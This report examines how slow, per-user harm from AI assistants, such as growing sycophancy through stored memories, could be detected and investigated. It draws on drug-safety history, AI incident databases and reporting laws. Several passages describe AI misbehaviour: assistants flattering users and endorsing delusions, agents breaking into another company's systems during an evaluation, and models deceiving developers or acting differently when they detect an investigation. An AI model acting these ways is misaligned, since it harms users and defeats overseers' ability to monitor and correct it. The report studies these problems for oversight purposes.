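A fair replay requires the same memories that the assistant retrieved for the original question. A memory system may hold 200 notes about Ruth but give the model only five of them for a particular question, and a copy of all 200 would not show which five it received. *MemAdapter* (2026), which compares ways of reducing sycophancy, gives every method the same frozen set of retrieved memories.

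*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigation would need. The most useful for Ruth's case is a log of the model's complete inputs, which would contain her question, the retrieved notes and the company's standing instructions. The log should also include the replies, any reasoning the model wrote out, and the time of each exchange. Investigators also need to know what information the system could use for personalisation.

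To rerun an incident, they would need the same model version, settings and surrounding software. A log of changes to each version would help them decide which earlier model to try. If the company has deleted January's model, they can still test how Ruth's memory affects July's model, but not whether an update contributed to the incident.

Ezell and colleagues suggest that the initial report include the exact version and a redacted log, while the company keeps the full records for investigators. A reporting button can help staff find the matching logs by attaching the conversation's ID, as OpenAI's feedback form can.

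Short retention periods are a particular problem for slow drift. Ezell and colleagues cite Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Under such a policy, Ruth's January logs would be gone by March, long before she had any reason to complain. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when people use AI in riskier settings, such as for help with financial decisions.

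Because a model's replies vary, the investigator also has to run each condition many times. Ha and colleagues found that models sometimes changed their answers even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimise variation. Suppose Ruth's assistant objects to the lease 15 per cent of the time with her memory and 40 per cent without it. If the investigator runs each condition once, there is a 34 per cent chance of getting an objection only without the memory and a 9 per cent chance of getting one only with it. Otherwise, the two runs will give the same result. With 100 runs of each, the expected difference is 25 objections, with random variation of typically about six.

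Replaying someone's conversations also means reading private material, so the investigator needs consent. The students in Jain and colleagues' study agreed to take part and could delete anything they wanted to keep out of the research. Only six did, removing 14 queries in total. Someone reporting a harm may have much more to hide, and each deletion makes the replay less faithful. If Ruth's brother sent the report, he could not consent for her. Owen might refuse while he was ill because he trusted the assistant more than the investigator.

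### What a replay leaves open

A replay shows what changed the assistant's replies, but not whether those replies harmed anyone. Ruth might have signed the lease whatever the assistant told her. She received about 72 objections over the 26 weeks, and would have received about 104 if the rate had stayed at 40 per cent. Nobody can test whether the other 32 would have changed her mind.

The replay also keeps Ruth's side of the conversation fixed. If the assistant had objected more in March, she would have replied differently, and by July her questions and its notes would both have been different. Removing the memory in July therefore tests only how the notes affected one reply, not how the six months would have gone with a steadier assistant. An investigator could use another model to play Ruth, but its replies would only be guesses about what she would have done.

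This gap is smaller when the assistant's advice leads to harm through a step that someone can check. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man who became paranoid and began hallucinating after replacing table salt with sodium bromide, following misinformation from a chatbot. Logs could show what the chatbot advised, and a blood test could show bromide poisoning, but there is no comparable test for harm from hearing too few objections.

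### When the user and the assistant make each other worse

Owen's illness and his assistant, treated so far as rival explanations, may each explain part of his case. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a loop in which a vulnerable person confides in a chatbot, the chatbot validates an unusual belief, and the person becomes more convinced and uses the chatbot more. Isolation and lack of sleep can strengthen the loop. They consider it equally plausible that an existing illness leads to heavy use, which then makes the illness worse. Their paper describes a possible mechanism but does not measure how often it occurs.

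Logs could at least help establish the order of events. If Owen was writing about hidden messages at four in the morning before the assistant became more agreeable, the assistant probably didn't start the problem, though it could still have made the problem worse.

When two causes depend on each other, dividing the blame between them makes little sense. Suppose that an agreeable assistant never prevents a case of delusions, and that the following numbers of people per 1,000 develop delusions in a year.

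| | Balanced assistant | Overly agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 10 | 40 |
| Other users | 1 | 2 |

Of the 40 cases among vulnerable users with the agreeable assistant, 30 would not have happened with the balanced one, so the agreeable assistant was necessary for 75 per cent. Thirty-eight would not have happened if those users had been no more vulnerable than anyone else, so vulnerability was necessary for 95 per cent. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most cases needed both causes.

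An assessor looking at one of the 40 cases cannot tell whether it is among the ten that would have happened anyway. Deducting a point because the person was vulnerable would be a mistake in the other 30, because vulnerability alone could not have caused those delusions.

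## Slow and behavioural drug harms that reporting caught or missed

Regulators have dealt with drug harms that resemble per-user drift. Some took years to appear, and others changed patients' behaviour or were hard to tell from ordinary illness. Five of these cases help show which links in the chain are likely to fail for an assistant like Ruth's.

### Practolol: an illness nobody recognised

In June 1970 the British company ICI began selling the heart drug practolol as Eraldin. It damaged some patients' skin and eyes and gave others sclerosing peritonitis, an inflammation of the abdominal lining that can block the bowel.

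Four years passed before doctors connected these problems with the drug. According to a minister's account in Hansard (1976), the official record of the UK Parliament, patients with severe symptoms went to specialists, who saw enough of them to realise in 1974 that the eye and skin damage was of a new type and that almost all of these patients had taken practolol. A letter in the *British Medical Journal* described the pattern that June. The regulator had received earlier reports about practolol, but a minister described them in Hansard as "not of a nature to cause serious concern".

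The number of reports was still low when ICI wrote to doctors and pharmacists on 12 July 1974. That letter and a second in October prompted many more, and the regulator received 460 in 1974.

ICI withdrew practolol from general use in July 1975, but doctors kept sending reports. According to Hansard (1978), the total rose from 1,623 in November 1977 to 2,185 a year later. Doctors sent more reports in those twelve months than in all of 1974, even though most of the reactions had happened in 1974 or earlier. An analyst who looked only at when the reports arrived might have concluded that the drug was becoming more dangerous, years after most patients had stopped taking it.

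Patients harmed by practolol knew they were ill, but many had no reason to suspect the drug. Sydney Tierney, a Birmingham MP, told Parliament that he had started with one case in his constituency. He found six more after a local newspaper article, and a West Midlands action group found another 60. Most of those 60 had not known of any link until they read about it.

Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, used Yellow Card reports to measure the time from first taking practolol to the onset of peritonitis. In 201 cases, the average was 201 weeks, or nearly four years, and the longest was 606 weeks. Practolol was on general sale for only about five years, so the slowest reactions probably began long after the patient had stopped taking it. Hansard (1979) also mentions evidence of reactions that developed after treatment ended. In such cases, doctors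 could not have used dechallenge (stopping the drug to see whether the reaction subsides) to test for a link, because the patient was no longer taking it.

Mann's conclusion that the Yellow Card scheme could detect a reaction with a very long delay seems generous. Some reports of peritonitis reached the regulator around the time *The Lancet* published a letter about it in December 1974. But the regulator had only 60 to 70 of the eventual 201 reports by July 1976, so about two-thirds arrived after the drug had left general use. The reports were mainly useful for studying a reaction that doctors already knew about.

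Reporting failed because people didn't suspect the drug until specialists who had seen several cases made the connection. Nobody in Ruth's life has seen several cases like hers. Her accountant might make the connection if six clients signed bad leases in one year after taking advice from the same assistant, but only if the accountant thought to ask how they had made the decision.

### Dopamine agonists: a change in the patient's conduct

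Dopamine agonists act like dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease, restless legs syndrome and a hormone disorder. Some patients who take them start to gamble, shop or seek sex compulsively.

These patients, like Ruth, have an everyday explanation for what went wrong. Someone who loses their savings in a casino may well blame themselves, and their family may blame them too. Embarrassment gives them another reason not to tell a doctor, the person most likely to suspect the drug.

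Two of these drugs, pramipexole and ropinirole, went on sale in the US in 1997. *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists* (Gendreau and Potenza, 2014) treats gambling as already publicised as a possible side effect in 2004, but not compulsive shopping, hypersexuality or binge eating. By 2007, all four had been publicised. If those dates are right, recognition took up to seven years for gambling and roughly seven to ten for the others.

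Moore, Glenmullen and Mattison (2014), in *Reports of pathological gambling, hypersexuality, and compulsive shopping*, searched 2.7 million reports of serious events that the FDA received from 2003 to 2012. They found 1,580 events that matched ten standard terms for these behaviours. Sleep Review gives a partial breakdown of 628 cases of gambling, 465 of hypersexuality and 202 of compulsive shopping. The six dopamine agonists approved in the US accounted for 710 of the 1,580 events.

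| Drug | Events | Proportional reporting ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All six dopamine agonists | 710 | 277.6 |
| Pramipexole | 410 | 455.9 |
| Ropinirole | 188 | 152.5 |
| Aripiprazole, an antipsychotic with a partly similar action | 37 | 8.6 |

These ratios are far above the usual threshold of 2. The figures imply that about 9 per cent of the serious reports on dopamine agonists described one of these behaviours, compared with about one in 3,100 for all other drugs. In Reuters Health's *Parkinson’s drugs linked to impulse control disorders*, Moore explains that reports linking a drug with gambling or hypersexuality are extremely rare outside this group. Even a modest number of such reports about a dopamine agonist therefore stands out.

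The analysis does not show that reporting gave an early warning, because most of the ten years of reports it pools came after the publicity began. By then, doctors may have started asking patients on these drugs about gambling without asking other patients. Gendreau and Potenza point to studies suggesting that these behaviours may be no more common in Parkinson's patients on dopamine agonists than in the general population. The signal for aripiprazole is harder to attribute to publicity about Parkinson's drugs, because doctors prescribe aripiprazole for different illnesses.

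Reports have also remained scarce. Scavone, Stelitano and colleagues (2019), in *Drugs-Induced Pathological Gambling*, found 94 suspected cases in Italy's national database between January 2002 and July 2018, or fewer than six a year. Analysts could easily see the pattern once they had reports with a suitable code, but it was hard to get anyone to suspect a medicine in the first place when a person's character seemed to have changed.

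### Paroxetine: what the codes left out

The UK regulator noticed withdrawal problems with paroxetine, an antidepressant sold in Britain as Seroxat, fairly early. Its February 1993 newsletter described symptoms reported on 78 Yellow Cards in patients who had stopped taking the drug. Paroxetine later drew many more reports of withdrawal reactions than any other medicine. Even so, the regulator concluded that symptoms after stopping this type of antidepressant were rare and relatively mild.

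In October 2002 a BBC documentary about Seroxat (paroxetine) prompted 1,374 emails from viewers. *Paroxetine, Panorama and user reporting of ADRs* (Medawar, Herxheimer and colleagues, 2002) analysed these emails and 862 messages from an online forum. The most distinctive complaint about withdrawal was "electric head", a feeling of small shocks in the brain, often with a whooshing sensation. People found it hard to explain to their doctors, and one doctor insisted that it was the patient's anxiety returning. Many users had not connected their symptoms with paroxetine until they read other people's accounts.

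*A comparison of adverse drug reaction reports from professionals and users* (Medawar and Herxheimer, 2003) then examined the regulator's records of 1,370 withdrawal reports from health professionals, sent between 1990 and 2002. The descriptions averaged 40 words. Fewer than half of the records gave the dose in the proper field, and only 30 per cent gave the time to onset. Just 56 contained the word "electric".

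Coding removed more of the detail. The standard term for the shocks was "paraesthesia", which covers sensations such as tingling. Staff had filed six other reports under "electric shock", a term meant for electrical injuries, and four under "travel sickness". Among the first 78 withdrawal reports, five mentioned electric shock sensations, more than mentioned insomnia, tremor or confusion. Yet the 1993 newsletter listed those three symptoms and left out the shocks. The patient leaflet later mentioned "tingling sensations", so patients who felt electric shocks might not have recognised the description and might have been less likely to report them.

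The way the database recorded dates is especially relevant to drift. It calculated time to onset from the first day of treatment, so one suicide had an onset time of 181 days, although the written account showed that the patient had died four days after abruptly stopping the drug. Medawar and Herxheimer reread 91 reports of suicidal behaviour and linked 22 to the first week of treatment, 11 to a dose increase and 16 to withdrawal, together just over half. These figures cannot show that changes in dose caused the behaviour, since doctors often start or change treatment because a patient is getting worse. But an analyst who relied on the coded dates could not have investigated that possibility.

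The same thing could happen to Ruth's report. Six months passed between her first conversation and the lease, but the week in March when the assistant stored a note that she wanted encouragement might be more informative.

In a letter to Medawar, MHRA (2004) accepted much of the criticism of its coding. It agreed that "paraesthesia" did not accurately describe the shocks, promised to request a different term, and corrected the reports filed under "electric shock". But it pointed out that assessors could read the free text and an image of the original card, and that staff had followed up 38 of the 91 reports of suicidal behaviour. In the early 1990s it had detected a possible link with suicidal behaviour, but it thought further Yellow Cards could not confirm the link because depression itself could explain the cases.

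The emails had weaknesses too. Their senders had just watched a critical documentary, about a third gave no adequate evidence of having taken paroxetine, and most left out basic details such as age and dose. The emails and the Yellow Cards contained similar numbers of attempted suicides, 47 and 49, but the emails contained 92 references to thoughts of violence or self-harm and the Yellow Cards only two. The documentary discussed such thoughts, which probably prompted some people to mention them. Professionals probably also reported what reached their surgery or hospital and missed much of what patients were thinking. Reporting could miss Ruth's growing confidence in a bad plan for the same reason, since it is closer to a thought than to an event.

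People noticed the harm from paroxetine, suspected the drug and sent enough reports for the regulator to see a pattern. The weak point was judging what the pattern meant and how serious it was.

### Epoetin alfa: a changed product under the same name

Epoetin is a manufactured version of a hormone that prompts the body to make red blood cells. Kidney patients take it for anaemia. Rarely, a patient's immune system produces antibodies that block both the drug and the natural hormone. The bone marrow then almost stops making red cells, and the patient depends on transfusions. This condition is called pure red cell aplasia.

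Eprex, a brand of epoetin alfa, came into use in Europe in 1988. Doctors reported only three cases of pure red cell aplasia connected with epoetin in the first few years of its use, according to *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis*. *Erythropoiesis-Stimulating Agents in the Management of Anemia in Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that Eprex switched to a new stabilising ingredient, polysorbate 80, in 1998 but kept its name. Cases increased, and in 2002 European authorities ruled out injecting Eprex under the skin in patients with chronic kidney disease.

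More than 90 per cent of the cases were in patients using Eprex. *Three-year safety observation of subcutaneous administration of epoetin-zeta* gives the range of rates that studies found in kidney patients between 1998 and 2003.

| Brand | Active ingredient | Cases per 10,000 patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Eprex | Epoetin alfa | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| Epogen or Procrit | Epoetin alfa | 0.06 to 0.2 |
| Neorecormon | Epoetin beta | 0.14 to 0.2 |

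Reports that named only epoetin alfa would have mixed Eprex with brands that had much lower rates. Recording the brand separated them, and dividing cases by exposure showed that wider use alone did not explain Eprex's higher count. Investigators also needed the date when the ingredient changed, because the old and new versions of Eprex had the same brand name.

Researchers still disagreed about the mechanism. *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* describes two proposals. Polysorbate 80 may have drawn substances out of the syringes' uncoated rubber stoppers and so provoked the immune system, or the new formula may have been less stable at high temperatures. Regulators could restrict the product without knowing which was right. After the manufacturer reformulated Eprex and doctors received new safety guidance, the condition became rare again.

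In this case every step worked, although the process took about four years. It helped that the illness was rare and severe, and that doctors could confirm it by testing for antibodies.

An AI company could create a similar problem by replacing an assistant's memory software without renaming the assistant. The harm might then develop at a different pace for each user, as the antibodies did in each patient. If reports included the memory software version, analysts could compare the two versions even before anyone understood the fault.

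### Rofecoxib: a common illness with a new cause

More than 80 million people took rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from May 1999 until September 2004. It raised the risk of heart attacks, which are already common among older people with arthritis. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial that found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease. At that rate, a doctor with 50 such patients on rofecoxib would expect fewer than one extra case, and could not tell it from those that would have happened without the drug.

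Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, compared the World Health Organization's reporting database with European health records. By the third quarter of 2000, the health records showed a rate of heart attacks during rofecoxib use 4.5 times the rate at other times. The reporting database did not reach the threshold for a statistical signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the manufacturer had withdrawn the drug. About 93 per cent of the 2,422 reported heart attacks had occurred before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the warnings.

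This comparison probably makes reporting look worse than it was. Patadia and colleagues list search terms for acute and silent heart attacks but not the plain term "myocardial infarction", and they found no reports before late 2003. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way* found that heart attacks made up a large proportion of the reactions in FDA reports on rofecoxib from 1999 onwards. Lawyers sent many of the later reports, but doctors sent most of the early ones, so some doctors evidently suspected the drug.

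The health records also have limitations. Patadia and colleagues did not correct for other differences between patients, and they estimate that delays in obtaining the data could have postponed detection by six months to a year.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two other methods on the records of British family doctors:

- They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had had a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current use carried an 18 per cent higher risk than past use, and the link first became statistically clear with three years of data.
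- They compared patients' use of rofecoxib just before the event with the same patients' use at earlier times. This gave an 83 per cent higher risk and a clear link after two years.

The second method controls for differences between people, but rofecoxib was a new drug. If its use was still growing, patients would have been more likely to take it in the later period even if it were harmless. This may explain part of the gap between the results.

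*The Tell-Tale Heart* found that heart attack admissions at two Boston hospitals reached an unusually high level in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's launch. The excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. Admissions data did not depend on anyone suspecting a medicine. But the researchers knew which medicine to look for, while hospital staff in 2000 would have seen a rise with many possible causes.

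Randomised trials eventually showed that rofecoxib raised the risk of heart problems, although researchers misread the first warning. In the VIGOR trial, 0.5 per cent of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent on another painkiller, naproxen. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* explains that the trial had no placebo group, and that the researchers suggested naproxen might protect the heart. In September 2004 a placebo-controlled trial found a higher risk after 18 months on rofecoxib, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug that month. Comparing two AI assistants could be just as ambiguous, because finding that one objects to users' plans twice as often as the other would not show which gives better advice.

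Bad leases like Ruth's are common too. To find an excess of them, researchers would need business failure data linked to records of who used which assistant, which would be much harder to obtain than hospital records.

### The pattern, and how far to trust it

Suspecting the medicine was the step that failed most often. Someone with damaged eyes or a heart attack knows that something is wrong, but needs a reason to blame a medicine. That reason came from specialists who saw several similar patients, from publicity, or from research that did not rely on reports.

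Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, studied how 18 important reactions came to light and found that the first alerts were almost always anecdotal reports. To get earlier alerts during trials, Venning recommended recording events and comparing patients with themselves. After practolol, ministers also considered recording every symptom in patients on a new drug, whether or not a doctor suspected a link. William Inman, who had listed the reasons doctors fail to report, argued for this in a discussion printed with Crooks (1977), *The Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions*.

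These five cases cannot show how often reporting succeeds, because they were chosen for their resemblance to drift. They also leave out harms that nobody has discovered, and including those would make reporting look worse.

The selection also leaves out false alarms, which can come from medical records as well as from spontaneous reports. Crooks reports that in 1974 three research centres linked reserpine, a blood pressure drug, with breast cancer. One estimated that users had 3.5 times the risk. Several later studies found no link, but at least one country had already banned the sale of reserpine and related drugs.

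A fairer test would start with a list of suspicions and check whether each was later confirmed. Venning (1982) did this for suspected drug reactions, searching textbooks, journals and the UK regulator's files for verification over the next 18 years. A similar test for AI would need a dated list of suspected harms, including suspicions that proved wrong.

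## What AI reporting channels collect now

The closest equivalent to a collection of Yellow Card reports on slow harm from chatbots comes from the Human Line Project, a support group in Montreal. It works with people who believe that AI chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. Between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, it collected 137 accounts from people describing their own experience and 100 from people describing someone else's, all through a form on its website.

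Researchers at King's College London analysed these accounts in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*. After removing duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. Close relatives wrote 40 of the second-hand reports, and partners wrote 27.

Two clinicians read each report, and a third settled their disagreements. They found delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the beliefs. The first two clinicians agreed about delusions in 70.8 per cent of reports (kappa 0.52). The accounts were brief, and some did not say how firmly the person had held the belief. The two agreed even less (kappa 0.35) on whether this was the person's first episode of mental illness, which an assessor would need to know before weighing illness as an alternative cause.

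Nobody verified the diagnoses, and everyone in the sample had sought out a place to report a harm. The researchers therefore present the data as preliminary signal detection and make no claim about how common these harms are or whether chatbots caused them. The head of the Human Line Project co-wrote the paper, but the King's team did the coding independently.

The form for second-hand reports suits slow change better than a drug form does. It has a question about how the person's behaviour or emotions changed after they began using the AI, so a reporter can describe a trend without identifying a single event. Ruth's brother could answer it and tick "financial loss" in the list of harms. But the form has no question about the model version, the memory settings or any change in the chatbot itself. He would also have to suspect the assistant before he reported anything, and he is unlikely to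 contact a support group about chatbots because Ruth has stopped asking for his opinion.

### What users and bystanders know

The two kinds of reporter supplied different information.

| Share of reports that mention | First-hand | Second-hand |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Breakdown of a relationship | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Chatbot endorsing the person's beliefs | 37.9% | 25.6% |
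| Chatbot encouraging harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| How long the person had used the chatbot | 62.1% | 5.6% |
| How long the symptoms lasted | 17.9% | 74.4% |
| When the harm began | 34.7% | 58.9% |

Bystanders mostly described what happened to the person, while users said more about what the chatbot did. Some of these differences may come from the forms. For example, only the first-hand form asked about earlier diagnoses. All eight reports that mention recovery are first-hand. This may be because people can recognise their own delusions only after the delusions have passed, but eight reports are too few to show this.

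This division of knowledge makes time-to-onset analysis difficult, because few reports give both the start of use and the onset of harm. Only 33 first-hand reports gave an onset date and only five second-hand reports gave a length of use, so at most 38 of the 185 reports (about 21 per cent) contain both, compared with 27 per cent of the FDA reports of bone death. If Owen and his sister both reported, linking their reports could supply both dates, because he could say when he started using the assistant and she could say when he began to seem unwell.

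Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, and the middle half ranged from 5 to 24 months. The researchers suggest that risk may emerge over sustained use. This is possible, but the median is weak evidence for it because length of use is not the same as time to onset. Someone might become ill in the second month and keep using the chatbot for another ten. The study also had no comparison group, and many people who came to no harm had been using chatbots for a year by then.

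### Why so many cases seemed to begin in mid-2025

In the 86 reports with a usable date, most of the harms began between April and September 2025. The researchers point out that in April OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update and let ChatGPT draw on past chats. They note that the cluster may simply reflect growing use of chatbots.

It is hard to blame either April change. The faulty update lasted less than a week, so it could not have been the model used in a conversation that began in August. The memory feature stayed, but its effects would build up at a different pace for each user and might appear months apart. Dates grouped by quarter also cannot separate two changes made in the same month.

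The dates when the form is open could produce a similar cluster even if the rate of harm did not change. Suppose chatbots harm eight people every month, and one of the eight reports the harm after one month, another after two months, and so on up to eight months. The form accepts reports from August to January.

| Harm began | People harmed | Reports received |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 24 | 1 |
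| January to March 2025 | 24 | 9 |
| April to June 2025 | 24 | 17 |
| July to September 2025 | 24 | 15 |
| October to December 2025 | 24 | 6 |

Two-thirds of the reports concern harms that began between April and September 2025, although the number of people being harmed stayed the same throughout. Most people harmed in 2024 suspected a problem before the form existed, and most of those harmed in late 2025 had not yet identified the problem when it closed. How long people really take to notice a harm is unknown, but any form open for six months will tend to collect reports of harms that began shortly before or during that time.

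Users of other chatbots would be a useful comparison, because OpenAI's changes did not affect them. If their cases also clustered in mid-2025, growing use or the timing of the form would explain the clustering better than OpenAI's changes. But 68 per cent of all the reports involve ChatGPT, so perhaps only about 27 of the dated reports concern anything else.

### Public incident databases

AIAAIC is an independent repository of AI incidents and controversies, similar to the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. Sidhu and colleagues describe how each of the three defines an incident.

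| Database | Where cases come from | What counts as an incident | Includes near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Mainly news reports, plus public submissions | An alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Matters already public, plus public submissions | A "sudden" event that becomes public and causes or could cause harm | Yes |
| OECD monitor | Reputable news media | An event, circumstance or series of events that leads to harm | Not as incidents |

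AIAAIC's definition excludes Ruth's drift on two grounds: the change was not sudden, and nobody has made it public. An editor might accept the lease as a sudden loss, but the entry would begin in July and leave out the six months that matter. The AI Incident Database's definition requires only an alleged harm, so Ruth could submit the lease without proving that the assistant was responsible.

The OECD's wording fits best. A "series of events" could include six months of increasingly agreeable replies, and the definition covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to. However, the OECD's monitor relies on journalists, who are unlikely to write about one bakery's rent. If Ruth's case did reach the news, it would probably be because she was one of several people suing the same company, which would be too late for the monitor to give an early warning.

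The AI Incident Database tries to widen its coverage with a leaderboard of people who submit reports. The leaderboard probably rewards volunteers who search the news more than it rewards someone with one bad experience to describe.

How a case is classified in a database affects whether anyone can find it later. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems because its editors expect reasonable people to classify the same incident differently, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. One system, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. Ruth's rent counts as a tangible harm, but the earlier loss of honest advice is intangible at most. A search for financial losses might therefore find her case in July but would not find another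 user in the same position in May.

### What the law requires companies to report

Legal duties to report, by contrast, fall on the companies that make or supply AI. In the table, the triggers and deadlines for two of the laws come from Sidhu and colleagues, and the details of New York's law come from *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article by the news outlet The Paypers.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline |
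|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
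| New York, RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its reporting duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring people or assessing their credit, to report serious incidents. The Act's original timetable applied the article from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, and the reporting duty will cover little until those rules begin. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the Commission has published a template for those reports.

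Of these laws' definitions, the EU's comes closest to covering slow drift. A serious incident can be a "malfunctioning" as well as an incident, and it can lead to harm indirectly. Nothing in this wording requires the fault to have started on a particular day. If Owen had ended up in hospital, his assistant's growing agreement with his beliefs could arguably qualify. But an ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the report would have to come under the rules for general-purpose models. Ruth's case is weaker because she lost money on a contract she chose to sign, which is hard to describe as serious harm to property.

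Even in Owen's case, the law would apply only after serious harm, because the EU definition leaves out near misses. A company that discovered in May that thousands of its assistants were drifting would have nothing to report until someone was badly hurt. Even then, the 15-day deadline would help only if the company learned of the injury and its possible connection with the assistant, which it might not if Owen's sister never contacted it.

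California's definition lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

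Only deception of the developer can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. An assistant that flatters a baker does not qualify, because it is misleading its user. The resulting harm would not qualify even if it were widespread, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If 25,001 users each lost $40,000 on a bad lease, the total would exceed $1 billion, but the losses would not come from a single incident.

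An incident much more dramatic than Ruth's has already fallen below California's reporting threshold. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security evaluation. California officials said that the breach did not require a report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

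New York is about to adopt the same definition. An earlier version of its law set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final text covers some incidents that the earlier one would have missed, but it still does not cover anything like per-user drift.

### Dates and causes on the official forms

A case that did meet a legal threshold would run into some, but not all, of the same problems as Ruth's drug form. The European Commission's template has separate fields for when an incident began, ended and was detected. Ruth could enter January as the start and September as the date of detection, so an analyst would at least see the eight-month gap.

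The end date is less clear. Sidhu and colleagues point out that it could mean the day the company fixes the system or the day the harm stops, and Ruth's lease runs for ten years. The template also does not say how precise a date must be. One existing classification system handles a related problem by marking uncertain entries as uncertain. If reporters could mark dates as known, estimated or unknown, Ruth would not have to make up an exact day in January.

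To identify the product, the Commission asks for its number in an EU database, a serial or batch number, and the software version. None of these would record what Ruth's assistant had stored about her. The OECD's proposed reporting framework collects more information about how people were using the system. Reporters can call AI a contributing factor instead of the direct cause, which describes Ruth's case more fairly, and the possible causes include overreliance. Ruth did rely on the assistant too much, but an analyst who saw only "overreliance" might look for a problem with her and not with the product.

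### Proposals from autumn 2026

Several groups proposed ways to improve reporting after the summer's incidents. GovAI wants developers to report near misses as well as harms, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, trial protections for companies that report early and frankly, and checks that companies make the repairs they promise.

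Collecting reports of near misses would have captured the Hugging Face breach, but the drift in Ruth's case produced no near miss that anyone would recognise. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve could help more. If that data included earlier versions of the assistant's stored notes about a user, an investigator could reconstruct Ruth's assistant as it was in January, whatever had prompted the investigation. But GovAI's brief is mainly about AI agents that break out of their limits, so a rule based on it might require logs of an agent's actions and leave out stored notes about users.

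The Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University has made a different criticism of New York's law. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the resources used to train a model are a poor guide to its risk. They would assess risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. Ruth's assistant only gives advice, so it would probably rank low on independence and control of tools.

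Two of Matias and Zhang's other suggestions would make smaller cases easier to report. They want reporting to cover everyone involved in supplying an AI product, because the developer of a freely available model may never see what happens when another company builds an assistant on it. They also want reporting to be less burdensome, since they believe the New York law gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. A small company that sold a bookkeeping assistant might then report that its customers' assistants were becoming less critical. But they say there are no standards yet for what counts as an incident, so it is unclear whether anyone would accept the report.

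They also warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise the problem. This affects any investigation by replay. If a model could detect that an investigator was replaying Ruth's question about the lease, it might raise objections that it would not have raised with her.

The Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange could in principle accept a finding about a trend, but it is mainly for security failures of a kind that doesn't include an assistant agreeing too readily.

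Researchers at CSET go further than any of these groups and argue that companies should have to report every incident and near miss, however minor. Supporters of broad reporting point out that some harms look insignificant one at a time but become severe in aggregate, as drift can. Sidhu and colleagues note that broad reporting would be costly, especially if officials must read each report. A company with 500 million weekly users would also need some way to decide which disappointing answers to report. Without a measure of drift, it would probably choose the ones that users had complained about and miss Ruth's case, because she has not complained.

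### The Yellow Card and the limits of a medical device

The Yellow Card scheme covers software only if it is a medical device. In UK law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating an illness. An app sold as a treatment for depression is therefore likely to be a device, while an app sold for relaxation and general wellbeing usually is not, even if many of its users are depressed.

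The device rules don't cover Owen's assistant, even though it may have contributed to a psychiatric illness, because its maker sells it as a general assistant. They could cover a symptom checker that gave him one wrong answer about a rash.

Even in a hospital, it can be hard to tell which AI products are medical devices. Many doctors now use ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, from the UK health technology news site HTN, quotes MHRA guidance that a product is not a medical device if it only transcribes, summarises conversations, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. Other voice products do qualify as medical devices.

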